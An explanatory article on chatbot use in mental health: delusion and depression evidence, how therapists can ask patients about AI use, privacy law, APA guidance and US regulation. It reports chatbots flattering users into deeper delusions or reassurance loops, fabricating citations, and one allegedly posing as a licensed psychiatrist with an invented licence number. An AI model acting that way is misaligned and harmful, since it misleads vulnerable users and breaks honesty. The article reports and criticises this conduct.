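"AI-associated psychosis" is a label for delusions that begin or get worse while someone is using a chatbot heavily. It isn't a diagnosis, and it doesn't mean the chatbot caused the delusions. A 2026 review in the journal Psychiatric Services, which Kahlon and colleagues summarise, collected 26 apparent cases of psychosis and two of depression and suicide among heavy chatbot users. In the APA's survey, 15% of the psychologists in the smaller group had noticed distorted thinking or delusions.

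Marc Augustin and colleagues have proposed an "amplification spiral" to explain how a chatbot could make delusions worse by adding to them. A man might, for example, suspect that his neighbours are sending him signals with their porch light. He describes the pattern to a chatbot, which starts to call the flashes "signals" too. It draws on what he has told it before, perhaps about a dispute over a fence, to suggest why the neighbours might be doing it. If it is also sycophantic, it tells him that he is right to trust his instincts. He comes back the next night with a more elaborate theory, which becomes the starting point for the chatbot's next answer.

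Transluce's tests with simulated users and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels each support part of this account. They make the spiral plausible but don't show that it has caused psychosis in real patients, because simulated users can't become ill and nobody in the experiments became delusional.

The 26 cases can't show it either. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in a single idea, and any of these could lead to long nights with a chatbot. Heavy use may be an early symptom, or it may be worsening an illness that had already begun. A systematic review that Kahlon and colleagues cite concludes that generative AI might amplify delusions in vulnerable people, but that its ability to produce psychosis in someone who wasn't already vulnerable is unclear.

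Case reports also can't show how common the problem is. ChatGPT has more than 800 million regular users, according to an OpenAI figure quoted by Brenner and colleagues. If, for illustration, one in 5,000 of them would develop psychosis in a given year even without chatbots, about 160,000 users a year would become psychotic for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Finding 26 people with both psychosis and heavy chatbot use is therefore unsurprising, even if chatbots don't cause psychosis. But the small number doesn't show that the problem is rare, because doctors and journalists write up only a few of the cases they see, and many patients never mention the chatbot.

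To estimate the risk, researchers would need to follow a large group of people, record their chatbot use before anyone became ill, and compare how often heavy and light users developed delusions. They would also have to allow for earlier illness, drug use and sleep. In August 2026, Kahlon and colleagues described the evidence as case reports and media accounts and called for studies of this kind.

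### Depression and frequent AI use

The best-known survey on AI and depression has the same problem of cause and effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) uses answers collected from 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI every day. On the PHQ-9, 32.0% of daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and other traits, the odds were about 30% higher among daily users.

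The figures are equally consistent with AI use causing depression and with depression leading people to use AI. About 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with just under 10% of the rest. Depressed people might use AI more because they are lonelier, sleep less or have more problems to ask about, without AI affecting their mood. Something else, such as losing a job, could also cause both. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

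Some details don't fit a simple harmful effect of AI. People who used it several times a day had slightly fewer symptoms than those who used it once a day, although both groups had more than people who never used it. If AI itself were harmful, the heaviest users would probably have had the most symptoms. The link between AI use and symptoms was strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and wasn't significant among those aged 18 to 24, which doesn't fit the assumption that young people are most at risk.

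Respondents to the survey reported how often they used "artificial intelligence", but not whether they used it for their mental health. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, while use for work or school was not. But personal use includes looking up recipes and planning holidays as well as talking about a divorce, so the survey can't show whether confiding in a chatbot helps or harms anyone.

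*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, looked separately at each purpose for which students used generative AI. How often they used it had no association with depression once the researchers allowed for other differences between students. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more depressive symptoms, but the links were a little stronger for students who used it for programming or help with writing. Heavy coursework is a more natural explanation for those stronger links than the AI use itself, and loneliness could likewise explain the link with companionship.

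An experiment could separate these explanations by asking a random half of frequent users to stop for a few weeks. Perlis and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which a short break from social media very slightly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, and they suggest considering the same approach for AI.

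## What should therapists and patients do about it?

Therapists should ask all their patients about chatbots, and patients should say what they use them for, even if the use seems trivial. Nobody has shown that this helps patients recover faster. But asking takes less than a minute and has little obvious downside, although interpreting the answer is harder.

### How to ask

A therapist who waits for patients to bring up chatbots will miss most of those who use one. If 40% of patients use one for their mental health and 36% of those mention it, a psychologist with 30 patients has about 12 who use one and knows about four of them. Bernaerts and colleagues therefore advise therapists to ask patients whether they use one. Psychiatrist Darlene King also wants the question included in routine history taking, according to ConsultantLive.

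*Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how* (Saba and Weeks, 2026), a two-page article in JAMA Psychiatry, recommends a way for therapists to talk with patients about their AI use. Sentio reports that the APA has since published advice adapted from it. The therapist first makes it easy for the patient to say yes. In an interview with NPR, the US public broadcaster, Saba suggested mentioning how many people now use ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking, "Is that the case for you?" He compares this to asking about sleep, diet, exercise or alcohol, which therapists do without implying that the patient has done something wrong.

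If the patient says they use AI, the therapist asks what has helped before asking what hasn't, because starting with the problems would make the therapist seem to have already made up their mind. What has helped can also show what the patient isn't getting elsewhere. Someone who values replies at 3 a.m. has trouble at night, and someone who values not being judged may be holding something back in therapy.

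The therapist then offers to talk about risks, and does so if the patient agrees. The therapist asks first because people often defend a habit when someone criticises it uninvited. Therapists also ask permission in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that researchers have tested in many trials on drinking and drug use, but not on chatbot use.

Therapists can also keep discussing the patient's AI use and invite the patient to bring in their prompts and the AI's replies. Saba expects these to be a "treasure trove" of information. A transcript shows what the patient asked, which may differ from what they remember asking. But two hours of chat can run to dozens of pages, so it is more practical for the patient to choose one exchange that mattered.

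A transcript can also omit a patient's suicidal thoughts. Kahlon and colleagues describe an interview study in which some users felt rejected when a chatbot responded to their distress with a safety message, and one began to censor what they typed. A therapist who finds no mention of suicide in a patient's chats still has to ask about it.

### What to ask next

Most of the 12 users in the example probably need only a short discussion. If the group resembles the online panel of adults under 50, one or two may regularly spend hours talking to AI about their mental health. The therapist needs some way to identify those patients.

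In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes a case much like one his team sent to over 100 clinicians. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety spends several hours a night with a chatbot that he says understands him better than anyone, and he has stopped attending a support group that used to help. Most of the clinicians were curious about the chatbot, but many did not ask how much the patient used it or when. Torous gives no percentages, so it is unclear how many failed to ask.

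To give clinicians better questions, Torous's team and the Society of Digital Psychiatry brought together more than a dozen professionals from six continents. Their framework covers five topics:

- dose and pattern, meaning how often, how long and at what time of day;
- content, including whether the patient keeps returning to the same subject;
- function, or what the patient gets from it and how they feel afterwards;
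- substitution, such as giving up a support group or seeing less of friends;
- the chatbot itself, including whether the patient would share a transcript.

The patient's diagnosis affects how a therapist should read the answers, since twenty minutes of chatbot use a day could be harmless for one patient and part of the illness for another. Torous's group pointed out that repeated reassurance can strengthen OCD, while a chatbot that keeps a conversation going may help a depressed patient dwell on the same thoughts. Someone with an eating disorder may ask whether a meal or a habit is acceptable and get approval for something dangerous.

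The GUIDE framework is more useful for deciding what to do after asking the questions. Brenner and colleagues named it after its five steps: gather, understand, inform, document and evaluate. They ask whether the chatbot is a "bridge" towards the patient's goals or a "detour" around them. The therapist and patient agree on what improvement would look like, when they will check for it, and what would make the patient cut down on using the chatbot or stop. The framework also covers the end of therapy, when the patient may keep using the chatbot but no longer have anyone to notice if things go wrong.

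Brenner and colleagues separate tools the therapist recommends from those the patient has chosen. A therapist who recommends an app should check its evidence and privacy terms. If the patient already uses ChatGPT, the therapist only has to discuss it, and doing so is not an endorsement. They insist that patients can decline to answer and that therapists should not demand to see private chats. Torous's question about sharing a transcript fits this advice as long as the patient is free to refuse.

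The frameworks differ slightly on whom to ask. Brenner and colleagues include the question at intake, but elsewhere they recommend asking when AI use is "clinically relevant" and say that no settled nationwide duty requires therapists to ask everyone. Therapists can't know whether a patient's AI use is relevant without asking, so the sensible compromise is to ask everyone the opening question and keep the others for patients whose answers call for them.

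### A patient who asks about his partner every night

Suppose Ben, who sees a psychologist for anxiety, has spent two months asking ChatGPT about his partner, Sofia. At his next session, the psychologist says that many people talk to chatbots about stress or relationships and asks whether he has tried it. Ben says he does it most nights.

Ben's use of AI at night is not alarming in itself. Rula's *Addressing client AI use in therapy*, a guide from a therapy company, cites an analysis of over 500,000 health conversations in which use for emotional well-being and checking symptoms peaked in the evening and at night. The psychologist asks Ben what he finds helpful about it, and he says it calms him enough to sleep. She then asks whether it has ever made him feel worse, and works through the topics in Torous's framework.

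| Topic | Answers that suggest the chatbot is helping | Answers that suggest it is part of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and pattern | Ten minutes before bed, less after a good day | Two hours, often past 1 a.m., and he is exhausted at work |
| Content | How to tell Sofia that he feels left out | Whether Sofia still loves him, reworded until the answer is yes |
| Function | He works out what to say and goes to sleep | He is calm for a few minutes, then has to ask again |
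| Substitution | He used to lie awake worrying | He used to ring his brother or talk to Sofia |
| The chatbot itself | He notices when it gets things wrong | He says it understands Sofia better than he does |

If Ben's answers are mostly in the middle column, the psychologist can leave the habit alone or use it, for instance by asking him to rehearse a difficult conversation with the chatbot before he has it with Sofia. The best test of whether the chatbot is a bridge to talking with her is whether he then has the conversation.

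Answers like those on the right suggest that Ben is using ChatGPT for reassurance. Telling him to stop immediately might leave him with no way to calm himself, and he might hide his use. The psychologist could instead ask him to write down the worry and what he predicts Sofia will do, then wait until morning to see whether he was right. They might agree to count the nights he asks ChatGPT about her and the times he talks to her directly. If after two weeks he has gone from seven nights a week to three and has told Sofia he is worried, the plan is working. If nothing has changed, they could try a week in which he rings his brother in the evenings instead of using the chatbot.

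The psychologist should also find out why Ben isn't talking to Sofia. Vaile Wright's example of a patient who uses a chatbot to avoid a difficult talk with a spouse applies only if the talk would be safe. If Sofia threatens or hits him, his silence may be protecting him, and an exercise in being more open with her could put him in danger.

Some answers call for immediate clinical attention. Ben might say that he has thought about killing himself, that he has been following Sofia, or that ChatGPT is passing him hidden messages from her. He might have stopped his medication on ChatGPT's advice, or be sleeping three hours a night and feeling full of energy. The psychologist would put the questions about chatbots aside and assess his safety and mental state as she would with any patient. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 clinical guide, lists active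 suicidal thoughts, psychosis and severe substance use among the conditions in which a chatbot should not replace care.

Attachment to a chatbot is less clear-cut. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate topic because a strong bond may matter even when the patient has no delusions, is in no danger and is coping well. If Ben said he would be bereft without ChatGPT, the psychologist would have a reason to explore what it gives him, but not necessarily a reason to ask him to stop using it.

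### What the APA tells patients

The APA considers chatbots suitable for organising thoughts, exploring coping strategies and preparing for appointments, according to eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*. The APA advises against using them to diagnose a condition, interpret psychological tests, make major life decisions or get through a crisis. Mitch Prinstein led the expert group behind the APA's *Guide to Navigating AI-Generated Advice Thoughtfully and Safely*, Scientific American reports.

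Its first rule is to check mental health or medical information with a professional, because chatbots can be wrong and still sound certain. This is easier for someone who already has a therapist, although a question about mixing two drugs should go to a pharmacist or doctor and shouldn't wait until the next therapy session. The rule works only if the patient gives the professional's answer more weight. Some of King's patients have instead used the chatbot to check the psychiatrist, telling her that ChatGPT has known them for two years and doesn't think they have schizophrenia. King responds by going back over the symptoms and earlier assessments with the patient.

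The APA also recommends asking chatbots for strategies from research-backed therapies, such as evidence-based ways to worry less. That makes vague or invented advice less likely, and the reply may name a technique the patient can look up. But asking for evidence-based advice doesn't make a chatbot check the evidence. It can call an unstudied technique evidence-based, cite a paper that doesn't exist, or recommend a good technique for the wrong problem. For instance, someone who uses slow breathing to stop panic attacks may not learn that the feelings pass by themselves. The APA tells users to verify medical information even when a chatbot cites legitimate sources, according to TecnoAndroid's *Chatbot AI e salute mentale*.

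To counter sycophancy, patients can ask a chatbot what they are overlooking, or ask it for several options. This probably helps, since Pulipaka and colleagues cut sycophancy sharply by telling chatbots to put accuracy first. But their instructions were several paragraphs long, and a single sentence from a patient may do much less. A chatbot told to disagree may also do so when the patient is right. For example, someone whose partner is abusive could ask what she is overlooking and get a list of reasons to be more understanding.

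Questions can also contain hidden assumptions. If Ben asks ChatGPT why Sofia is losing interest, he has told it that she is, and it will probably explain why. He would do better to ask why she might be quiet this week. Find Psychologist's *Should You Ask an AI Chatbot for Personal Advice?* recommends replacing "Should I end this relationship?" with a request for questions to think about before deciding. People rarely notice their own assumptions, especially when they are upset, so Ben may need his psychologist to point out the first few.

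The American Psychological Association advises limiting use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. This advice addresses the risk that products that encourage long conversations will displace other activities. The APA sensibly sets no number of minutes, because no research has established a safe amount. But a time limit does little to stop someone from repeatedly seeking reassurance. Five one-minute questions could keep Ben anxious all day without disrupting his sleep. Limiting how often he asks about Sofia would be more useful to him. Find a Psychologist lists repeated requests for reassurance that never lasts as a reason to talk to a professional.

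Patients should also be suspicious if a chatbot suggests that they pull away from the people in their lives. Prinstein told Scientific American that people should be careful of anything "trying really hard to develop a relationship with you" while its maker profits from the interaction. Watching for such suggestions would help a user notice when a companion app tells her that her friends don't understand her, but not a gradual drift in which the chatbot never criticises anyone and she stops calling people. Distance is sometimes good advice, such as when the other person is violent, so the suggestion is a reason to consult someone else, not proof that the chatbot is wrong.

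The firmest rule, which TecnoAndroid attributes to the APA, is that people should seek human help immediately if they think of harming themselves or others, see or hear things that others don't, or develop intense, distressing beliefs that nobody else shares. The last sign is the hardest to act on, because someone with a delusion usually believes it is true. While well, a patient with a history of psychosis could agree on the warning signs with a therapist and a relative. In the United States and Canada, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call or text 988.

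### How much of the advice anyone has tested

Almost all of this advice is expert opinion. Kahlon and colleagues write that assessing chatbot use is reasonable, but that no study has yet shown that the proposed ways of reducing harm improve psychiatric outcomes. Brenner and colleagues call GUIDE unvalidated and acknowledge that they developed it without patients. Hudon and colleagues drew AWARE from the literature and did not test it as a questionnaire. Torous's case study tested what clinicians ask and provides some evidence that they need a framework, but it did not test whether his framework works.

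The frameworks agree, but their agreement adds less support than it might seem to because they aren't fully independent. Hudon and colleagues built on earlier recommendations to ask patients about AI, and the APA and Rula both adapted Saba and Weeks's approach.

Some of this advice has indirect support. Cutting down on reassurance is a standard part of exposure therapy for OCD, which has done well in many trials, so it makes sense to do the same with a patient who seeks reassurance from ChatGPT. The advice to ask a chatbot to challenge your views has support from tests with simulated users, but not from trials with patients. Tests of older chatbots strongly supported the warning about crises. The newest models do much better when someone is openly suicidal, but the warning remains sound because a chatbot still can't sit with a person or take away the pills.

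Researchers could test the opening question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning half the therapists in a large clinic to ask it at intake. They could then compare how many patients in each group disclosed chatbot use and how their symptoms changed over three months. This would show whether asking gets more patients to disclose, but detecting an effect on symptoms would take a much larger study, because only a few patients in each caseload are likely to use chatbots in ways that affect their treatment.

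### Privacy

American law treats what Ben tells his psychologist about Sofia differently from what he tells ChatGPT, even if he uses the same words. The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers information according to who holds it. It applies to health insurers, to most clinicians who bill them electronically, and to companies that handle records on their behalf. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is usually none of these, however intimate the conversation. But if a hospital or clinic supplies the chatbot under contract, the company may come under HIPAA.

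Therapists who don't bill insurers may also fall outside HIPAA, but state law and professional rules still require them to keep what patients say confidential. They can break confidentiality only in limited circumstances, such as suspected child abuse or a serious threat to someone's life. In 1996 the US Supreme Court also recognised a privilege that generally keeps what patients tell a licensed therapist out of federal court cases, and the states have their own versions. A chatbot is not a licensed therapist, so if Ben and Sofia ended up in a custody dispute, Sofia's lawyer would probably have a much better chance of getting Ben's chats than his therapist's notes.

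How a company handles the chats depends on its terms and the user's settings. Find a Psychologist warns that companies may store conversations, have them reviewed for safety or quality, use them to improve the product, or sell them. Consumer protection and state privacy laws still apply, so a company can't break its own privacy promises, but those promises may still permit training on conversations. Users can look for a setting that turns off training and delete old chats, though deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already happened. They can also leave out names, addresses, workplaces and record numbers. This also protects Sofia, who never agreed to have her private life typed into ChatGPT.

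If Ben brings in a transcript and his psychologist files it, HIPAA protects the copy in his health record, assuming the law covers her practice. The company's copy gets no added protection. Ben can delete the chat from his account, but he usually can't make his psychologist delete the transcript from his record, because state rules require clinicians to keep records for years. Other clinicians treating him may be able to read the transcript, and an insurer may see parts of the record when it reviews a claim.

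HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes to record or analyse what was said in a session and keeps apart from the main record. She generally needs the patient's written permission to share them. Her separate notes on discussing the transcript with Ben would probably qualify, but the transcript itself probably wouldn't, because it records a conversation with ChatGPT rather than a counselling session.

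For most patients, it is therefore better for psychologist and patient to look at the chat together on the patient's own screen, as some of Piatakhina Giré's clients do, and not to file a copy. The psychologist can write that Ben seeks reassurance from a chatbot most nights and that they discussed the risks, and then note what they agreed to try. Brenner and colleagues likewise recommend recording only what matters clinically. If the chat contains a threat or a suicide plan, the psychologist needs to record what she learned and what she did about it.

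Patients should agree with their therapist before emailing transcripts between sessions. Ben might send a message about suicide at midnight and assume that his psychologist has read it, when she won't open it until Thursday. She shouldn't paste his transcript into a consumer chatbot for a summary, because that would give his private information to another company. If she uses an AI program to record sessions and draft notes, HIPAA requires a written agreement with the company that handles the recording, and she should tell Ben that the program is running before he reads his chats aloud.

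## What are the profession, companies and lawmakers doing?

Most of the new rules and reviews cover products that claim to offer therapy or companionship. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT for either purpose, so these rules and reviews do little for a patient who uses it as a second therapist, except in a crisis.

### What the professional associations want

In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association tells people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but accepts that they may be appropriate as a "supportive adjunct" to treatment by a professional. The survey's respondents described a similar use five months later, so the APA objects mainly to the products patients are using, not to extra help between sessions.

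The APA wants developers to remind users persistently that they are talking to an AI, encourage them to take breaks, and make chatbots less human-like. It also wants chatbots to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, such as those about self-harm or disordered eating. It says independent auditors should check the safety, effectiveness, bias and data security of products for mental health support before release, and people should keep reviewing a representative sample of the products' conversations afterwards.

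Two of the APA's requests could conflict. It wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory, so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. This might also reduce sycophancy, which rose in tests when models had a profile of the user. But the APA also wants chatbots to stop feeding reassurance-seeking, and a chatbot that has no record of earlier conversations can't detect that Maya has asked about the same friend five nights in a row.

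The APA wants lawmakers to require privacy settings that protect users by default, ban companies from selling what people tell chatbots, and ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It also wants standards for every tool that people use for mental health, whatever its maker intended. These standards would be the biggest change, because many existing rules depend on what a company claims its product is for.

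Psychiatrists want much the same things. In the American Psychiatric Association's survey, 86% of members supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, 83% supported stronger privacy protections, 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots, and 77% wanted the FDA to clear therapy apps. They agreed far more about regulation than about whether AI is useful. But the questions on standards and clearance were about mental health apps, so the answers don't show how many psychiatrists would hold ChatGPT to the same standards or require the FDA to clear it.

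### The APA's badge programme

APA Labs, part of the APA's sister organisation for professional interests, began awarding badges to digital mental health products in August 2025. In April 2026 it opened a public library of these products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*.

Companies choose to apply and pay a fee, according to APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. They submit documents such as privacy policies, security reports and clinical studies. Evaluators from ORCHA, an organisation that reviews health apps, then try the product to see whether it works as described, and an APA Labs panel makes a final check. APA Labs' *Criteria* lists six areas: the product's purpose and claims, scientific evidence, safety and regulation, privacy, technical security, and ease of use. If a product uses AI, evaluators also examine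 what the AI does, what could go wrong and how the company controls those risks.

To earn a bronze, silver or gold badge in an area, a product must meet 90% of the criteria that apply to it and every criterion that APA Labs treats as essential. The overall badge is the lowest of the six area badges, but APA Labs does not seem to follow this rule consistently. In September 2026, APA Labs' *Behavioral Health & Wellness* listed BrainHQ, a brain-training app, and Cora, an AI companion for therapy clients, with silver badges overall, although both had bronze results in at least two areas. A psychologist choosing an app should therefore look at the result for each area, especially scientific evidence.

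That category of the library contained six products, and only Cora and Kai.ai used AI. Cora comes closest to an approved second therapist, because it lets therapists guide exercises and gives clients a chatbot to talk to between sessions. It received bronze for scientific evidence. Kai.ai, the platform in the Israeli student trial, had a gold badge.

So far the programme has worked more like coaching than an exam. Tanya Carlson, who runs APA Labs, said in *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs* (Spichak, 2026) that she didn't believe any applicant had ultimately failed to earn a badge, because companies fixed the problems that evaluators found. Those fixes may well have improved the products. But if nobody fails, the badges can't show how a typical app would do, since companies with weak products can choose not to apply.

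The badge also means less than patients might assume. APA Labs says it is neither an endorsement nor a guarantee of effectiveness. Two months after Kai.ai appeared in the library, Arthur Evans was still telling Scientific American that nothing on the market was good enough.

The programme is for mental and behavioural health technology, and the category contained no general-purpose chatbots. Carlson told Spichak that APA Labs was concerned that users were moving towards AI not built for mental health. Patients can use the library to find an alternative to ChatGPT, but not to check whether ChatGPT is safe.

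### What chatbot companies have changed

Chatbot companies have made four main kinds of change: crisis referrals, break reminders, age measures and training against sycophancy. The evidence is best for crisis replies, where OpenAI's own simulations and Transluce's independent tests both showed large improvements.

*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites platform data showing that over a million people a week share suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT or seek help with them. Even if only 1% of replies fell short, roughly the rate in OpenAI's simulations, and each person got one reply, that would be 10,000 poor replies a week. The real number could be higher or lower, because real users may differ from simulated ones and most people exchange more than one message.

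In an August 2025 post, OpenAI announced break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions and denied measuring success by the time users spend. It gave no results showing that people who see a reminder stop, sleep more or feel better. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time. It is less likely to help an anxious patient who knows how long they have been asking but can't bear to stop without an answer.

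Companies' protections for minors matter little for adult patients. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters that November. Both changes depend on the company knowing a user's age or on a parent setting up the controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported large falls in sycophancy, but each company measured its own models' replies. Neither result shows that patients became less dependent on AI or less certain of a mistaken belief, which is what a psychologist would want to know.

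### Limits on AI therapy

In the United States, states have done most of the lawmaking. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covered 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and listed 16 that had become law.

Nevada and then Illinois passed the first bans on AI therapy in 2025. Under the Illinois act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, with civil penalties of $15,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025).

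Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Tennessee's law is narrower than the others because it prohibits AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Becker's gives January 2027 as the start date of Rhode Island's law, while Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) gives June 2026 for the state's rules for therapists.

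Utah allows therapy chatbots if they protect users' health information and disclose that they aren't human, according to Newsday. An app that is legal in Utah could therefore be illegal to sell as therapy in Illinois.

### False licences and companion chatbots

California's AB 489, a law in force since January 2026, instead prohibits AI products from using titles or wording that imply a health care licence. Manatt Health reports that Colorado, Georgia and Idaho passed laws in 2026 that prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers.

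In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and had given an invented Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company broke long-standing law against practising medicine without a licence. If that argument succeeds, the state could stop such a chatbot without first proving that it harmed a patient. No court had ruled on the argument when Manatt Health described the case in the summer.

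California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for mental health crises and give minors extra protection, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York requires companies to remind all users at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, while California requires regular reminders only for minors.

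These laws could cover ChatGPT, depending on how courts read their definitions. California's definition includes AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which ChatGPT arguably does for the British man who considered it a friend. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate such a relationship, so OpenAI would have a stronger argument that ChatGPT falls outside it.

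### The Food and Drug Administration

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. When the agency's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, their chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

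Companies can avoid the device rules by making milder claims. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA's January 2026 policy treats claims to promote relaxation or manage stress as "general wellness". An app maker can therefore offer help with stress and still attract users with severe anxiety. At the November meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the line between wellness and treatment doesn't work, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which sells a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, replied in effect that existing rules handle the main risks of low-risk wellness products.

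In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on generative AI medical devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency uses its discussion paper to consider evaluating them somewhat as the medical profession evaluates and credentials physicians, and to ask whether telling users to "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice any less directive. That question is relevant to ChatGPT, which often adds such a line. But the paper is about medical devices, so an answer would affect ChatGPT only if the FDA also decided that ChatGPT was one.

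### Which rules would reach a patient's ChatGPT?

The table shows how each law would apply to Ben, the anxious patient who asks ChatGPT about his partner most nights, if he lived in a state with that law.

| Legal approach | What brings a product under it | Would it cover Ben's chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI therapy (Illinois, Nevada) | Offering therapy through AI, or claiming that AI can provide it | Probably not, if OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT as therapy |
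| Ban on implying a licence (California) | Titles or wording that suggest a licensed professional | Only if ChatGPT makes such a claim |
| Duties on companion chatbots (California, New York) | A human-like relationship with the user | Possibly, but mainly for disclosure and crises |
| Medical device rules (FDA) | A maker's intention to diagnose or treat | No, unless OpenAI intends ChatGPT for treatment |

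It is unclear whether the Illinois and Nevada laws against AI therapy apply to general-purpose chatbots. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*, a news article rather than a legal analysis, treats both laws as banning these chatbots from providing therapy. That could be right if answering a user's request counts as offering therapy. Abhigna Yerabati, for example, told ChatGPT to act as her therapist. A company that lets its chatbot play that role for hundreds of hours has a weaker defence than one whose chatbot occasionally gives advice about a partner.

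A three-hour reminder would do little for Ben. He would not see it if he stopped after two hours, and he already knows that ChatGPT is an AI. Knowing this did not protect people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A crisis procedure would help him more if he became suicidal.

None of the four approaches deals with his problem, which is that ChatGPT keeps answering the same question. Of the 16 enacted laws in Gluck and Fryc's tracker, only Washington's is coded as having a provision on sycophancy. Lawmakers may have good reason to hesitate, because it is much easier to prove that a chatbot invented a licence number than to prove that it was too agreeable.

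A draft federal bill from June 2026 would block state laws on AI model development, but not on AI use, for three years, Manatt Health reports. Many of the state chatbot laws would probably remain in force because they regulate use.

### Could strict rules take help away?

The main argument against strict limits is that many people have no therapist to go back to. In the survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, 90.1% of AI users with mental health conditions gave accessibility as a reason for using AI and 70.4% gave low or no cost, according to the policy brief. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the chatbot company Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back".

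Bans on AI therapy may also remove the wrong products. Therabot reduced symptoms in a randomised trial, but a company that offered something like it as treatment, with no clinician involved, would be an obvious target of the Illinois ban. ChatGPT has much weaker evidence but would probably stay available because OpenAI doesn't offer it as treatment. If people who lose a specialised app turn to ChatGPT instead, the law could leave them worse off. Nobody appears to have measured how often people make that switch.

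The APA argues that chatbots shouldn't become an excuse for neglecting human care. Its advisory calls putting unregulated chatbots ahead of investment in that care "an abdication of our responsibility". The policy brief warns of a "two-tier" system in which privileged people see therapists and everyone else gets software. These are good arguments for training and paying more therapists, but doing so takes years, and the arguments don't justify taking a chatbot away from someone who has no other help now.

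A stronger reply is about safety. People without a therapist have nobody to notice when a chatbot makes things worse, so a bad product may harm them more than it would a patient who sees a psychologist every week. The FDA's advisers were hesitant even about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for patients with major depression who didn't want ordinary therapy. According to RAPS, they were reluctant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide.

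Many of the proposed safety rules can be met without reducing access. A chatbot can refer suicidal users to a crisis line, keep conversations private and avoid claiming a licence while remaining free and available at night. Access is therefore a weak argument against those duties, but a much stronger one against a ban that covers a tested app for mild depression, particularly if the alternative is a four-month wait.
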